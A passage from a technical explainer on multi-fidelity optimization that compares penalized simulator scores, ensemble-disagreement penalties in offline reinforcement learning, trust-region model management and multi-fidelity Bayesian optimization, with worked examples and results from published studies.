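The extra real trials alone do not explain the improvement. On the walking task, the researchers also tried optimizing directly on the robot with 20 trials, improving the simulator's best gait with ten steps of local search on the robot, and fitting a surrogate to the real scores. All three gave worse gaits than the transferability approach.

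### Replacing the robot with an accurate simulator

Koos and colleagues also ran a test with a simple simulator and an accurate one. The best gaits in the simple simulator covered nearly 14,000 mm, while the maximum in the accurate one was only 1,300 to 1,400 mm. An optimizer using only the simple simulator would therefore favor gaits with scores about ten times higher than any gait could reach in the accurate one.

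When errors are this large, a small λ may not penalize them enough. Suppose one of the 14,000 mm gaits covers no distance in the accurate simulator, so its gap is also 14,000 mm. With λ = 0.5, its penalized score is still 7,000 mm, at least five times what the best gait that doesn't exploit model error could score. The transferability approach avoids choosing λ in advance, but someone still has to set the final limit on the disparity.

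The correlation between the predicted disparity and the true one was 0.76. If the relationship is roughly linear, the predictions account for about 58% of the variation (0.76²). This is enough to guide a search away from the worst regions, but individual predictions can be far off, and the optimizer will favour controllers whose disparity is underestimated.

The researchers proposed combining a simple simulator, an accurate simulator and the real robot in a single search. The accurate simulator could then provide many comparisons for each real trial, but real trials would still be needed to find errors that both simulators share.

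### Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding good outcomes. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the training uses a fixed set of recorded data and no new trials. If the algorithm learns a model from the data and optimizes a policy inside it, no new experience corrects the model's errors. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed penalizing the reward at every step:

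r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and u is an estimate of the model's prediction error for that state and action.

Their guarantee has the same form as the one for two simulators, but it applies to the policy's real return. It assumes that u is at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action. Then the learned policy's real return is at least that of any other policy, minus 2λ times the total u that the other policy would accumulate along its path in the model. A policy that stays close to the recorded data accumulates very little u, so the learned policy should do about as well as the one that produced the data.

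The proof connects errors in single steps to the error in the total return by considering a policy that runs in the model for j steps and in reality from then on. Switching one step later changes the expected return only through the model's error in that step, and the size of the change depends on the real returns from the states that step leads to. Adding up these changes, from a run entirely in reality to one entirely in the model, gives the difference between the two returns. A single error can therefore eliminate all the reward that would have followed it. In one version of the theorem, with rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step, λ has to be 99.

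The practical algorithm does not satisfy the assumption, because nobody knows the model's true error. Yu and colleagues trained seven neural networks on the same data and kept the five that predicted best. Each network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and u is the largest predicted standard deviation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tested a version in which u measures how far the networks' mean predictions differ, a measure later work often calls ensemble disagreement.

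The next table shows average returns on three of their tasks. The recorded data came from simulated robots that were learning to run forward. In the first task the robot had to jump, and in the second it had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, so good policies had to behave in ways the data didn't cover. The third task kept the original goal. All three tasks used a physics simulator in place of the real world.

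| Penalty | Jumping | Running at an angle | Running forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 | 2,531 | 6,406 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 | 6,449 |
| True model error | 3,819 | not available | 6,984 |
| None | −981 | 19 | 6,409 |

The penalty made no difference to running forward, where the data already covered the relevant behaviour, but the runs at an angle failed without it. The jumping result is less clear, because the runs without a penalty varied enormously (standard deviation 5,625) and an older algorithm with no penalty averaged 2,971. The estimated penalties did about as well as the true error, which suggests that u does not have to be exact. With the penalty, the algorithm worked at an angle of 45 degrees but still failed at 60 and 90.

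Ensemble disagreement and an inter-fidelity gap have different causes. The networks in an ensemble share a design and training data, so they disagree mainly where data are scarce. Two hand-built simulators disagree wherever their equations lead to different results, even for behaviour engineers have studied for decades. An ensemble also has no higher-fidelity member whose prediction could replace the others, so its disagreement can show that a prediction is unreliable but not in which direction it is wrong.

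### What has changed since MOPO

The formula has changed little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, still gives r − λu as the generic penalized reward. Researchers compute u in several ways. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the largest difference between any two networks' predictions. *MOBODY* (2025) applies a penalty from seven networks when some of the data come from a source system whose dynamics differ from the target's, a problem that resembles the two-simulator case.

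Policies trained this way have run on real robots. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from about an hour of real data and without a physics simulator. Their penalty was the variance between five networks' predictions, which in their tests rose with the model's actual error as predictions went further into the future. The data came from a competent policy that never fell, so the model only had to be accurate for a narrow range of behaviour.

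Choosing λ remains difficult. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained policies for the same robot with different values of λ. At 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but then collided with things or failed to walk. At 2 or above, the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. A value of 1 worked well, but the researchers note that the right value may differ between tasks.

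Two papers try to avoid a single fixed weight. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a Pareto set of policies, ranging from high predicted return to low uncertainty, and chooses between them state by state once real trials begin. This is close to the transferability approach, except that the choice can change during a run. *UNIQ* (2026) adapts its caution to each state and calibrates it on held-out data. It contrasts this with MOReL (2020), which applies a hard limit and gives an enormous penalty to any step into a region where the ensemble disagrees too much. Calibration should help with poorly scaled estimates of u, but held-out data from the same recordings provide little information about states that only an optimized policy would visit.

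Some of the benefit of these penalties may have little to do with model error. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which makes the penalty zero. The methods then failed completely on most tasks, though they should have improved if model error were the only problem. The paper attributes the failure to the short simulated runs that these algorithms use. A run can end in a state from which the algorithm never starts a new run, so it has to guess that state's value, and nothing corrects the guess. With a learned model, a penalty can hide this problem. A good result from a penalized method is therefore only weak evidence that u identifies model error.

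### Good plans that penalties discard

A penalty gives a *false alarm* when it rejects a plan that would have worked in reality. Koos and colleagues concede that their method can avoid good real behaviour because the simulation predicts it badly. The simulator may give a low score to a gait that walks well, as the cheap model does with plan D. Or the gait may do well in both simulation and reality but move differently in each, so that the disparity is large although the scores agree.

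The map of the four-legged robot gives some idea of how much performance the penalty can sacrifice. The best real gaits covered about 1,500 mm, while those found by the transferability approach averaged 848 mm. False alarms don't explain the whole difference, because a search with ten real trials would probably miss the best gait anyway. But the method had no way to look for good gaits in regions where the simulator was wrong.

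A second simulator can also cause false alarms. Eaton, in *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016), evolved kicks for a small humanoid robot in one simulator and used another as a pass-or-fail check. Five of ten kicks were unstable in the second simulator, but he ran them on the robot anyway. Four made the robot fall, and the other was effective but left the robot wobbling badly at the end. Rejecting that kick might still be reasonable, since a fall can damage the robot and another kick is easy to evolve.

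Penalties on uncertainty also cause false alarms by rejecting plans merely for being unfamiliar. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the recorded data come from it. The models in an ensemble trained on these data disagree roughly ten times as much about the second machine. With a large enough λ, the policy always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out far more often. A policy trained without the penalty, across the range of models in the ensemble, tries the second machine briefly and then keeps to the better one. It does slightly worse than the penalized policy when the second machine is bad, but much better when it is good.

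The same group measured the effect of the penalty on 12 standard walking and running tasks, using an algorithm designed to work without one. The average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with λ = 0.2, 73.1 with λ = 1 and 57.4 with λ = 5. Strong penalties lowered scores most on low-quality data, where the best actions are rare or missing and a policy has to go beyond the recordings. But on one set of recordings from a hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

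Penalties are still useful. In Ni and colleagues' comparison on the 12 tasks, MOPO averaged 70.3 and VIPO, a conservative method from 2025, averaged 83.6, slightly ahead of their own algorithm, which uses no penalty. On a set of maze tasks, the best conservative method that learns a model scored 64.9, while theirs scored 28.8. A penalty seems most worthwhile when the data cover a narrow range of behaviour and the policy won't be able to learn from mistakes after deployment.

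These results also depend on information that a truly offline system would not have. On most of their benchmark tasks, Yu and colleagues tried λ = 1 and λ = 5 and reported the best final performance in the environment that stood in for reality. Ni and colleagues tuned other settings the same way and describe this as common practice. The theory does not supply a usable λ, so it has to be chosen using real trials. Choosing it by the model's predicted scores alone would lead to λ = 0, where exploitation is worst.

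Disagreement can also guide a search without lowering any plan's score. Ni and colleagues stop a simulated run once the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the recorded data. Dann and colleagues respond to disagreement by changing the model. They search for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in reality, then correct the simulator along that policy's path. If the correction succeeds, a good plan in that region can receive an accurate score, whereas a penalty would have kept its score low.

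## Correcting the cheap model and limiting each optimization step

Penalties rely on estimates of the gap across the whole range of plans, and these estimates are worst far from the expensive runs, where a search tends to end up. An optimizer can avoid depending on them by staying close to a plan that the expensive model has already scored and running the expensive model again before moving on. Engineers call this *trust-region model management*. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues described it in 1998 in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. Designers already limited how far an optimizer could move on an approximate model, but the researchers knew of no proof that this practice led to a good design. Their method adjusts these "move limits" by a fixed rule instead of by intuition, as designers had done.

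### One step of the method

The optimizer starts from a plan x_k. It runs the expensive model there to get the score and the slope f_H′(x_k), which is the rate at which the score changes as the plan changes. It then corrects the cheap model so that both match:

m_k(x) = f_L(x) + [f_H(x_k) − f_L(x_k)] + [f_H′(x_k) − f_L′(x_k)] (x − x_k)

The first bracket shifts the cheap model up or down, and the second tilts it. Next, the optimizer looks for the plan with the highest corrected score within a distance Δ of x_k. This neighbourhood is the *trust region*. The expensive model scores the result, x⁺, and the optimizer divides the actual improvement by the predicted one:

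R = [f_H(x⁺) − f_H(x_k)] / [m_k(x⁺) − f_H(x_k)]

If the expensive score went up, x⁺ becomes the current plan; otherwise the optimizer stays at x_k. The improvement ratio R sets the size of the next region. With typical thresholds, the region shrinks if R is below 0.10, grows if R is above 0.75 and otherwise stays the same. A ratio above 1 counts as a success, so a plan isn't penalized for improving more than predicted.

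The ratio R depends on the size of the gap relative to the predicted improvement. Since m_k equals f_H at x_k, the gap that remains at the new plan, m_k(x⁺) − f_H(x⁺), is (1 − R) times the predicted improvement. A gap of one point is serious if the corrected model predicted a gain of one point, and minor if it predicted a gain of 20. A fixed penalty weight or a fixed limit on the gap treats both cases the same.

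### Two steps for the walking robot

We return to the walking robot, starting at stride frequency x = 2. Both models give this plan a score of 6, and we assume both scores rise there by 2 points per unit of x. The correction is then zero, and the cheap model appears to have no error. We set the first radius to 6, which covers the rest of the range.

| Step | From | To | Predicted gain | Actual gain | R | Decision |
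|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 14 − 6 = 8 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 | Reject, cut radius to 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 9 − 6 = 3 | 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 | 0.5 | Accept, keep radius at 1.5 |

In the first step, the optimizer exploits the cheap model's error and proposes moving to plan B at x = 8. The expensive model shows no improvement there, so the optimizer stays at x = 2 and cuts the radius to a quarter of the failed step's length. In the second step, it can only reach x = 3.5, where we assume the expensive model gives a score of 7.5. The cheap model still overestimates the gain, but half of the predicted gain is real.

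Suppose that at x = 3.5, where the cheap model is corrected, the expensive score falls by 0.7 points per unit while the cheap score still rises by 2. The corrected model subtracts 1.5 points from the cheap score, plus another 2.7 for every unit beyond 3.5, which reduces plan B's score from 14 to 0.35. That is also a poor estimate of its expensive score of 6, but the corrected model only has to be accurate near x = 3.5. There, its score now rises as frequency decreases, so the search closes in on the expensive model's peak just above x = 3.

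Every accepted plan has scored better on the expensive model than the one before it, so a plan that exploits only the cheap model's errors cannot be the final result. Such a plan can at most waste a run of the expensive model. The radius also limits how much optimization happens between checks. Tian and colleagues' planner, which failed more often the longer it searched, had no such limit.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

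Alexandrov and colleagues adapt a theorem by Michael Powell to show that, from any starting plan, the slope of the expensive model comes arbitrarily close to zero as the steps continue. Under a slightly stricter rule, which accepts a step only if R exceeds a small positive threshold, the slope converges to zero. A plan with zero slope is usually a local optimum, meaning no small change improves it, but it can also be a saddle point.

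The proof requires the expensive score to be smooth and have an upper limit. The corrected model must match the expensive score's value and slope at every current plan, and the model's curvature must stay bounded. Each step must also achieve a minimum share of the gain that the slope alone would predict within the region.

Short steps are reliable because the two models have the same slope at x_k. Close to that point they differ only in curvature, so halving a step roughly halves the predicted gain but quarters the error. In the example, a step of 1 from x = 2 would have raised the expensive score by 1.8 against a predicted 2, a ratio of 0.9. If only the values matched, the cheap model could slope upwards where the expensive one slopes downwards, and even the shortest step would then lower the expensive score.

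Real simulators can violate the smoothness condition. The score may jump when a gait suddenly starts to slip, and even the cheap model in our example has a corner at x = 4, where its slope drops from 2 to 1.

The theorem concerns only f_H, so convergence means the search has fully optimized the expensive model, including any errors in it. If plan C, whose score is too high in both models, is at a smooth peak of f_H, the method can converge to it with every ratio close to 1.

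### Savings when the two models disagree badly

Alexandrov, Nielsen and colleagues (2000), in *First-Order Model Management with Variable-Fidelity Physics Applied to Multi-Element Airfoil Optimization*, tested the method on what they considered a worst case. They wanted to reduce the drag of a wing section with a flap by changing the wing section's angle and the flap's vertical position. The expensive model included air viscosity and took about 21 minutes per run, plus 21 to 42 minutes to compute the slopes. The cheap model ignored viscosity and took 23 seconds. Changes that reduced drag in one model increased it in the other.

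A conventional optimizer needed 14 runs of the expensive model and 13 slope calculations, which took about 12 hours in total. The trust-region method needed three of each, took about 2.4 hours, and reduced the drag by about 13%. The researchers were surprised at first, but then found that the correction at the starting design was enough to reverse the cheap model's trend. The correction multiplies the cheap model's score by a factor that varies linearly with the design. The saving was about threefold in an earlier study whose models differed only in how finely they divided the space around the wing.

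A cheap model can therefore be useful for this method despite a large gap from the expensive one, as long as a simple local correction can remove the gap. The test had only two design variables, so it is weak evidence about problems with dozens. At worst, every step needs a new correction and the method becomes an ordinary optimizer running on the expensive model.

### When the expensive model gives no slopes

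Many simulators return a score but no slope, and estimating the slope by changing each variable in turn takes one extra run per variable. March and Willcox, in *Provably Convergent Multifidelity Optimization Algorithm Not Requiring High-Fidelity Derivatives* (2012), instead measure the gap between the cheap and expensive simulators at several plans around the current one. With n design variables, they need at least n + 1 plans, spread out enough to show the trend in every direction. They correct the cheap model by adding a smooth interpolation of these gaps. They can reuse earlier expensive runs at plans near enough to the current one, whereas the original method discards those runs after each step.

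The interpolation matches the slope only approximately. It has to be *fully linear*, which means that within a region of radius Δ, the error in the score is at most a constant times Δ² and the error in the slope is at most a constant times Δ. These bounds are enough for the convergence proof. When the corrected model looks flat, the algorithm rebuilds it in a smaller region to check whether the expensive model is flat there too.

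One of their tests was to find a wing section with a lift coefficient of 0.3 and a drag coefficient of at most 0.05, using 11 design variables. Two simple aerodynamic methods served as the cheap and expensive models. In a second version, they made the cheap model worse by giving it a lift target of 0.4. The table shows the average number of runs of the expensive model.

| Method | Good cheap model | Poor cheap model |
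|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimizer, expensive model only | 643 | 643 |
| Trust region, interpolated gap | 54 | 147 |
| Trust region, additive correction | 80 | 83 |
| Trust region, multiplicative correction | 123 | 642 |
| Global search with a Gaussian process for the gap | 118 | 285 |

The wrong target hardly affected the additive correction, probably because the penalties for missing the two targets, (L − 0.4)² and (L − 0.3)², differ by 0.07 − 0.2L, a linear function of the lift L. Adding a linear function can largely remove such an error. The multiplicative correction did no better than having no cheap model at all.

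March and Willcox also tried an expensive flow solver whose drag values were accurate only to a small tolerance. This noise violated the smoothness condition. The corrected model never became flat, but progress stopped and the radius shrank towards zero, which they used as a signal to stop. A shrinking radius can therefore mean either that the search has found a local optimum or that noise is preventing it from finding further improvements. *Adaptive Sampling-Based Bi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method for Derivative-Free Stochastic Optimization* (2024) extends the proof to simulators with random output. It repeats each simulation as often as the current step requires and proves convergence to a point of zero slope with probability one.

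A simpler way to reduce runs of the expensive model is to start optimizing on the cheap model and then switch. *Cost-Aware Iteration Allocation for Sequential Multi-Fidelity First-Order Optimization* (Ardestani-Jaafari, Hare and Huang, 2026) compared ways to decide when to switch, using 27 versions of a data-fitting problem with a single optimum. Fixing the number of cheap-model steps in advance took more computation than using the expensive model throughout in all 27 versions. Reconsidering the switch after every cheap-model step took less in all 27, with a median of 53% of the computation used by the expensive model alone. Too many cheap-model steps only wasted computation on this problem, because the expensive model always finished the search. On a problem with several peaks, they could also leave the search on the wrong peak.

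### Estimating how far the best plan would move

Trust-region methods call the expensive model repeatedly during the search, which is impractical if each run occupies a supercomputer for days and engineers can do fewer than five. For such cases, *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (Hart and van Bloemen Waanders, 2024) finds the best plan under the cheap model, then estimates how much correcting the model would change that plan.

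With a single design variable and a discrepancy term δ(x) = f_H(x) − f_L(x), the idea takes two lines. At the cheap model's best plan x̃, the slope f_L′(x̃) is zero. At the best plan of the corrected model, f_L′(x) + δ′(x) is zero. Approximating the first term by a straight line around x̃ and holding the second at its value there gives

shift = −δ′(x̃) / f_L″(x̃)

where f_L″ is the curvature of the cheap score. Suppose f_L(x) = 10 − (x − 5)², so that the best plan is 5 and the curvature is −2. If the estimated discrepancy falls by 1.2 points per unit, the best plan moves by −0.6, to 4.4, and its corrected score is 0.36 points higher than that of the old plan. A constant discrepancy of −3 would lower every score by 3 points and leave the best plan where it was. The method thus separates gaps that change the choice of plan from gaps that change only its score.

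The full method estimates the discrepancy in the simulated behaviour, such as the temperature at every point of a component, and not just in the score. One expensive run therefore supplies thousands of numbers. Even so, a few runs leave most of the discrepancy undetermined, and the method relies on assumptions about its size and smoothness for the rest. In another paper in the same series, Hart, van Bloemen Waanders and colleagues (2025) describe these assumptions as crucial and hard to specify.

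In one example, the task was to inject a substance into a flow so that its concentration reached a target value downstream. The cheap model assumed a constant flow speed, while in the expensive model the speed depended on the concentration. A single run of the expensive model was enough to reduce the error, measured with that model, from 0.0033 to 0.0013. However, the method is not guaranteed to converge, and its straight-line approximation fails when the discrepancy between the models is large.

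Later in the series, Madhavan, Hart and van Bloemen Waanders (2026) found that the straight-line update stopped improving even as they added expensive runs. They now introduce the discrepancy gradually, in three or four stages, and update the best plan at each stage. In a test problem, two or three expensive runs closed 90% of the gap between the result of the cheap model's plan and the best attainable one.

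Madhavan and colleagues also warn against always testing the current best plan. If the two models happen to agree exactly at x̃, the estimated discrepancy is zero everywhere, so the best plan doesn't move and the engineer runs the same simulation again and learns nothing. They instead test nearby plans where the discrepancy is most uncertain. Two runs chosen this way, one after the other, gave a better plan than six chosen all at once.

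### Local refinement or global search

A trust region suits an engineer who already has a reasonable design and can run the expensive model after every step. The sensitivity approach suits an engineer with a good cheap model and only a few expensive runs, made outside the search. Both methods stay near their starting point. If the expensive model had a higher peak at x = 6.5, the search that settled just above x = 3 would miss it, although engineers can restart from several plans.

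A global search can find distant peaks, but it may propose plans far from any expensive run, where the estimated gap between the two simulators is mostly an assumption. In March and Willcox's tests, the better choice depended on the problem. On a standard two-variable test function, the global search needed about 28 expensive runs, while their method usually needed more than 60. When they minimized the drag of a wing section, the global search did not come within 20% of the lowest drag in 1,500 runs. The trust-region methods solved that problem with far fewer runs than a conventional optimizer.

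Some recent methods combine the two. *MF-SCBO* (2026) uses a trust region in a search guided by Gaussian processes, and can centre the region on a plan whose expensive score has only been predicted. If the prediction looks unreliable, it first runs the most accurate model on that plan.

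## Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization: when a gap counts as uncertainty

*Bayesian optimization* is a global search for problems in which each evaluation is expensive and returns a score but no slope. It repeats four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate, usually a Gaussian process, to all the runs so far.
2. Use the surrogate's means and variances to choose the next plan. The formula for this choice is the *sampling rule*, which most papers call an acquisition function.
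3. Run the simulator on that plan.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to the first step.

When the budget runs out, a separate *recommendation rule* chooses the plan to put forward.

One common sampling rule chooses the plan with the highest *upper confidence bound*, μ(x) + kσ(x), where μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation, and k is a number such as 2. A plan can rank first because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. Running the plan is worthwhile in both cases, since it finds a good plan or rules out one that might have been good.

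With a cheap and an expensive simulator, the sampling rule must also choose which one to run. A cheap run saves computation, but the gap between the two simulators' scores leaves some doubt about the expensive score. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Do and Zhang (2023) recommend using both simulators whenever the score takes a lot of computation and cheaper models exist. Experiments with misleading cheap models suggest more caution, and much depends on how a method represents the gap.

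### MF-GP-UCB: a fixed allowance for the gap

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, assume that the gap has a known limit ζ, so that |f_L(x) − f_H(x)| ≤ ζ for every plan. Their algorithm, MF-GP-UCB, fits one Gaussian process to the cheap runs and another to the expensive runs. Each gives an upper bound on the expensive score:

U_L(x) = μ_L(x) + kσ_L(x) + ζ

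U_H(x) = μ_H(x) + kσ_H(x)

Both bounds hold with high probability, so the algorithm uses the smaller one for each plan and picks the plan where that bound is highest.

The algorithm then chooses which simulator to run. If kσ_L(x) is at least a threshold γ, the cheap score is still too uncertain, so it runs the cheap simulator. Otherwise it runs the expensive one, because even perfect knowledge of f_L would leave f_H uncertain by ζ in either direction. One choice for γ is ζ times the square root of the cheap simulator's cost divided by the expensive one's. If ζ is 3 and a cheap run costs a hundredth of an expensive one, γ is 0.3.

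The four invented plans show how much depends on ζ. Suppose the cheap scores are known exactly, nobody has run the expensive model yet, and running it on one plan would give no information about the others.

| Plan | f_L | U_L with ζ = 3 | U_L with ζ = 8 | f_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 13 | 18 | 9.6 |
| B | 14 | 17 | 22 | 6 |
| C | 13.5 | 16.5 | 21.5 | 13.2 |
| D | 9 | 12 | 17 | 12 |

With ζ = 3, the algorithm runs plan B first and finds a score of 6. It runs C next and finds 13.2. A and D cannot score above 13 and 12, respectively, so neither needs an expensive run. With ζ = 8, all four plans need an expensive run. C wins in both cases, and both models overrate it.

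The assumption requires ζ = 8, because B's gap is 8. But the cheap model overrates B, and U_L remains a valid upper bound as long as the cheap model never underrates a plan by more than ζ. The largest underestimate here is 3, for plan D, so ζ = 3 would be enough. Limiting the gap in both directions can therefore make the search much less efficient when the cheap model mostly overrates plans.

Kandasamy and colleagues prove a bound on *simple regret*, the difference between the best possible expensive score and the best one found in an expensive run. For an ordinary search with n expensive runs, the bound is roughly

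√(β Ψ_n(X) / n)

where β is k² and grows slowly with n, and Ψ_n(X) measures how much n runs can reveal about the score over the whole range of plans X. It grows roughly in proportion to the volume of X. For MF-GP-UCB, once the budget is large enough, a smaller *good set* replaces X. It contains the plans whose cheap score is at least the best possible expensive score minus ζ + 3γ. If this is 4% of the range, the bound on regret falls to about a fifth (√0.04).

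A plan drops out of the good set only if it scores poorly on the low-fidelity model. Plans that exploit that model's errors score well on it, so they stay in the set, and the theorem does not guarantee fewer high-fidelity runs on them. The search has to use high-fidelity runs to reject them. In the paper's experiments, a simpler method searched the low-fidelity model first, then ran the high-fidelity model on the best plans it had found. Its regret often barely fell once the high-fidelity runs began, because it was stuck near the low-fidelity model's peak.

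ζ is usually unknown in practice, so Kandasamy and colleagues start it at 1% of the range of the first scores. When an expensive result differs from the cheap prediction by more than ζ, they run the cheap simulator on the same plan. If the measured gap also exceeds ζ, they raise ζ to twice the violation. One overrated plan can therefore raise the allowed gap for every other plan. They tested this procedure with the worst cheap source they could easily build, the expensive function multiplied by −1. The search fell behind methods that used only the expensive function, but it eventually reached a low regret.

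Manoj and colleagues replace the fixed ζ with an estimate for each plan, the absolute difference between the two predicted scores. This lets the allowance be large near plan B and small elsewhere. However, they use the autoregressive surrogate, which predicts little more than a rescaled low-fidelity score far from any high-fidelity run. If the scale factor is near 1, the estimated gap there is near zero, and so is the threshold γ computed from it. The rule then keeps choosing the low-fidelity simulator where nobody has measured the gap.

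They also propose a simpler rule that does not need ζ. It chooses the plan using only the surrogate for the expensive score, and runs the cheap simulator first only if no earlier cheap run is nearby. They report that, in tests on chemical reaction models, this rule gave consistent control over the number of expensive runs without slowing convergence.

### Multi-information source optimization: a learned gap for each source

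Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, treat the gap as an unknown function to be learned. Each cheap source ℓ has its own discrepancy term:

f_ℓ(x) = f_H(x) + δ_ℓ(x)

δ_ℓ has the opposite sign from the discrepancy term in the autoregressive formula, so it equals the inter-fidelity gap. One joint surrogate models the expensive score and the discrepancy terms as independent Gaussian processes, so a run of any source updates the predictions for every source.

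The variance of δ_ℓ determines how far a cheap run moves the surrogate's prediction. Suppose the surrogate predicts an expensive score of 8 for plan B, with a standard deviation of 4, and the cheap model then scores B at 14. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2, the prediction moves 16/(16 + 4) of the way to 14, reaching 12.8, and its standard deviation falls to 1.8. If the gap has a standard deviation of 4, the prediction moves halfway, to 11, and its standard deviation falls to 2.8. B's actual expensive score of 6 is less than two standard deviations from the second prediction but almost four from the first.

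The sampling rule is a version of the *knowledge gradient*. The value of a possible run is the expected increase in the best predicted expensive score, divided by the run's cost. Suppose the best plan has a known expensive score of 10, and another plan has a predicted score of 9 with a standard deviation of 3. A run on the second plan is useful only if the result raises that plan's predicted score above 10. The next table assumes that the run changes no other prediction.

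| Simulator | Standard deviation of the gap | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | none | 0.76 | 10 | 0.076 |
| Cheap | 3 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Cheap | 12 | 0.028 | 1 | 0.028 |

A low-fidelity run is the better use of the budget when the gap between the simulators is moderately uncertain, but the rule switches to the high-fidelity simulator when the gap is so uncertain that a low-fidelity run would hardly change the prediction.

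One test problem was to set stock levels for eight components to maximize a company's daily profit. Two simulators of the company differed by about 5% of the best score on average, but by as much as 31.8 points out of roughly 120 in a sample of 1,000 plans. The method improved on the best initial plan by 26.1 points and used 6.3% of the computation that Lam and colleagues' method needed for a comparable result. It mostly ran the faster, biased simulator. After 60 to 80 steps it began to make a few runs of a short version of the accurate simulator, and it rarely used the full version.

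Poloczek and colleagues also extend the model to groups of sources that share an error, such as two programs that solve the same equation on different grids. Each source has a group term as well as its own term. Suppose two low-fidelity sources each have a gap variance of 4. If their gaps are independent, the average of the two scores has a gap variance of 2. If the sources share 3 of the 4 units, the average has a gap variance of 3.5, so adding the second source reduces the variance very little. The main version of the model has no discrepancy term for the high-fidelity source and treats its score as the truth plus random noise.

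### One surrogate, opposite advice

Both methods treat uncertainty about the gap as a reason to investigate a plan. For the final recommendation, the same uncertainty should usually count against it. Suppose a surrogate gives these predictions for plans A and B before either has run on the expensive model, with k = 2:

| Plan | Predicted f_H | Standard deviation | Upper bound | Lower bound | Actual f_H |
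|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 0.4 | 10.3 | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 16 | 4 | 6 |

The upper bound is much higher for B. This makes B a sensible plan to sample next, because it might score as high as 16, and finding out that it scores 6 takes only one expensive run. But if the budget has run out and someone has to build one of the two plans, the upper bound is a bad basis for choosing. The *lower confidence bound*, μ(x) − kσ(x), is higher for A. It has the same form as the penalized scores used against model exploitation, with the standard deviation as the penalty and k as its weight.

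If the lower bound were used to choose runs, the search would test A and similar plans but rarely try unfamiliar ones. It could then miss a plan like D, which the cheap model underrates. Mistakes have different consequences at the two stages, so it makes sense to be optimistic when choosing runs and pessimistic when choosing the plan to build. Optimism in choosing runs is just as useful in searches for safety failures, where the target is a bad outcome instead of a high score.

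Once the expensive model has run on plan B, the standard deviation for B is zero (if the simulator has no noise) and both bounds equal 6. The measured gap then affects only the predictions for similar plans. Neither bound accounts for the difference between the expensive model and reality.

Published methods differ in which plan they recommend. Poloczek and colleagues return the plan with the highest predicted score on the expensive simulator, even if that simulator has never run it. In the example, their rule would return B, since 10 is more than 9.5. Manoj and colleagues return the best plan among those the expensive simulator has scored. This rules out plans that exploit only the cheap model's errors, but it can miss a better plan whose expensive score has only been predicted. A combined rule would use one last expensive run to check the plan with the highest predicted score.

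### When cheap sources mislead the search

An optimistic sampling rule works well only if the run it chooses can reduce the uncertainty that matters. Biswas, Valleti and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Towards accelerating physical discovery via non-interactive and interactive multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, in which the expensive function had a sudden jump near its peak and the cheap function was smooth. The search made 11 cheap runs and only 4 expensive ones, concentrated on the cheap function's peak, and returned a slightly wrong answer. They attribute this partly to the surrogate, which links the two levels symmetrically, without giving the expensive one priority.

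*Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (Zanjani Foumani, Shishehbor and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger failure on the Borehole problem, a standard test formula with eight inputs. An expensive run cost 1,000 units, and runs of the four cheap versions cost 10 or 100. After removing the two most biased cheap versions, the researchers ran a knowledge-gradient search in BoTorch, a popular software package. It returned a value of 10.02, although the true minimum was 3.98. No expensive run seemed valuable enough to justify its cost, so the search kept choosing cheap ones. On a second problem, the researchers removed the rule that stopped the search after 50 rounds without improvement, and it still missed the optimum.

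The biased sources cannot explain this result, because the worst of them had already been removed. Dividing a run's value by its cost can by itself keep a search from using the expensive model. The researchers' own method values cheap runs only for exploring uncertain plans, and expensive runs only for their chance of beating the best expensive score so far. It reports only plans that the expensive source has scored. It found the optimum on Borehole with the two remaining cheap versions.

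It failed when the strongly biased versions stayed in. The group's later paper, *On the Effects of Heterogeneous Errors on Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Zanjani Foumani, Yousefpour and colleagues, 2023), repeated the Borehole search 20 times with all four cheap versions, and 18 of the runs never improved on their starting point. Large local biases can inflate the surrogate's uncertainty about a cheap source. Since the sampling rule favors cheap runs with high uncertainty, it then chooses more runs of the same biased source. Those runs cannot resolve the uncertainty, and the rule rates the expensive runs that could as too costly.

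Removing biased sources in advance avoids this but can also discard useful information. In a one-dimensional example from the 2023 paper, one low-fidelity source was accurate for x below 5 and another for x above 5. Over the whole range, both seemed almost unrelated to the high-fidelity source, so the earlier test would have rejected them. The 2023 method keeps every source and is designed to use each one where it correlates with the high-fidelity source. It does this by estimating a separate noise level for each source and training the surrogate to give better prediction intervals.

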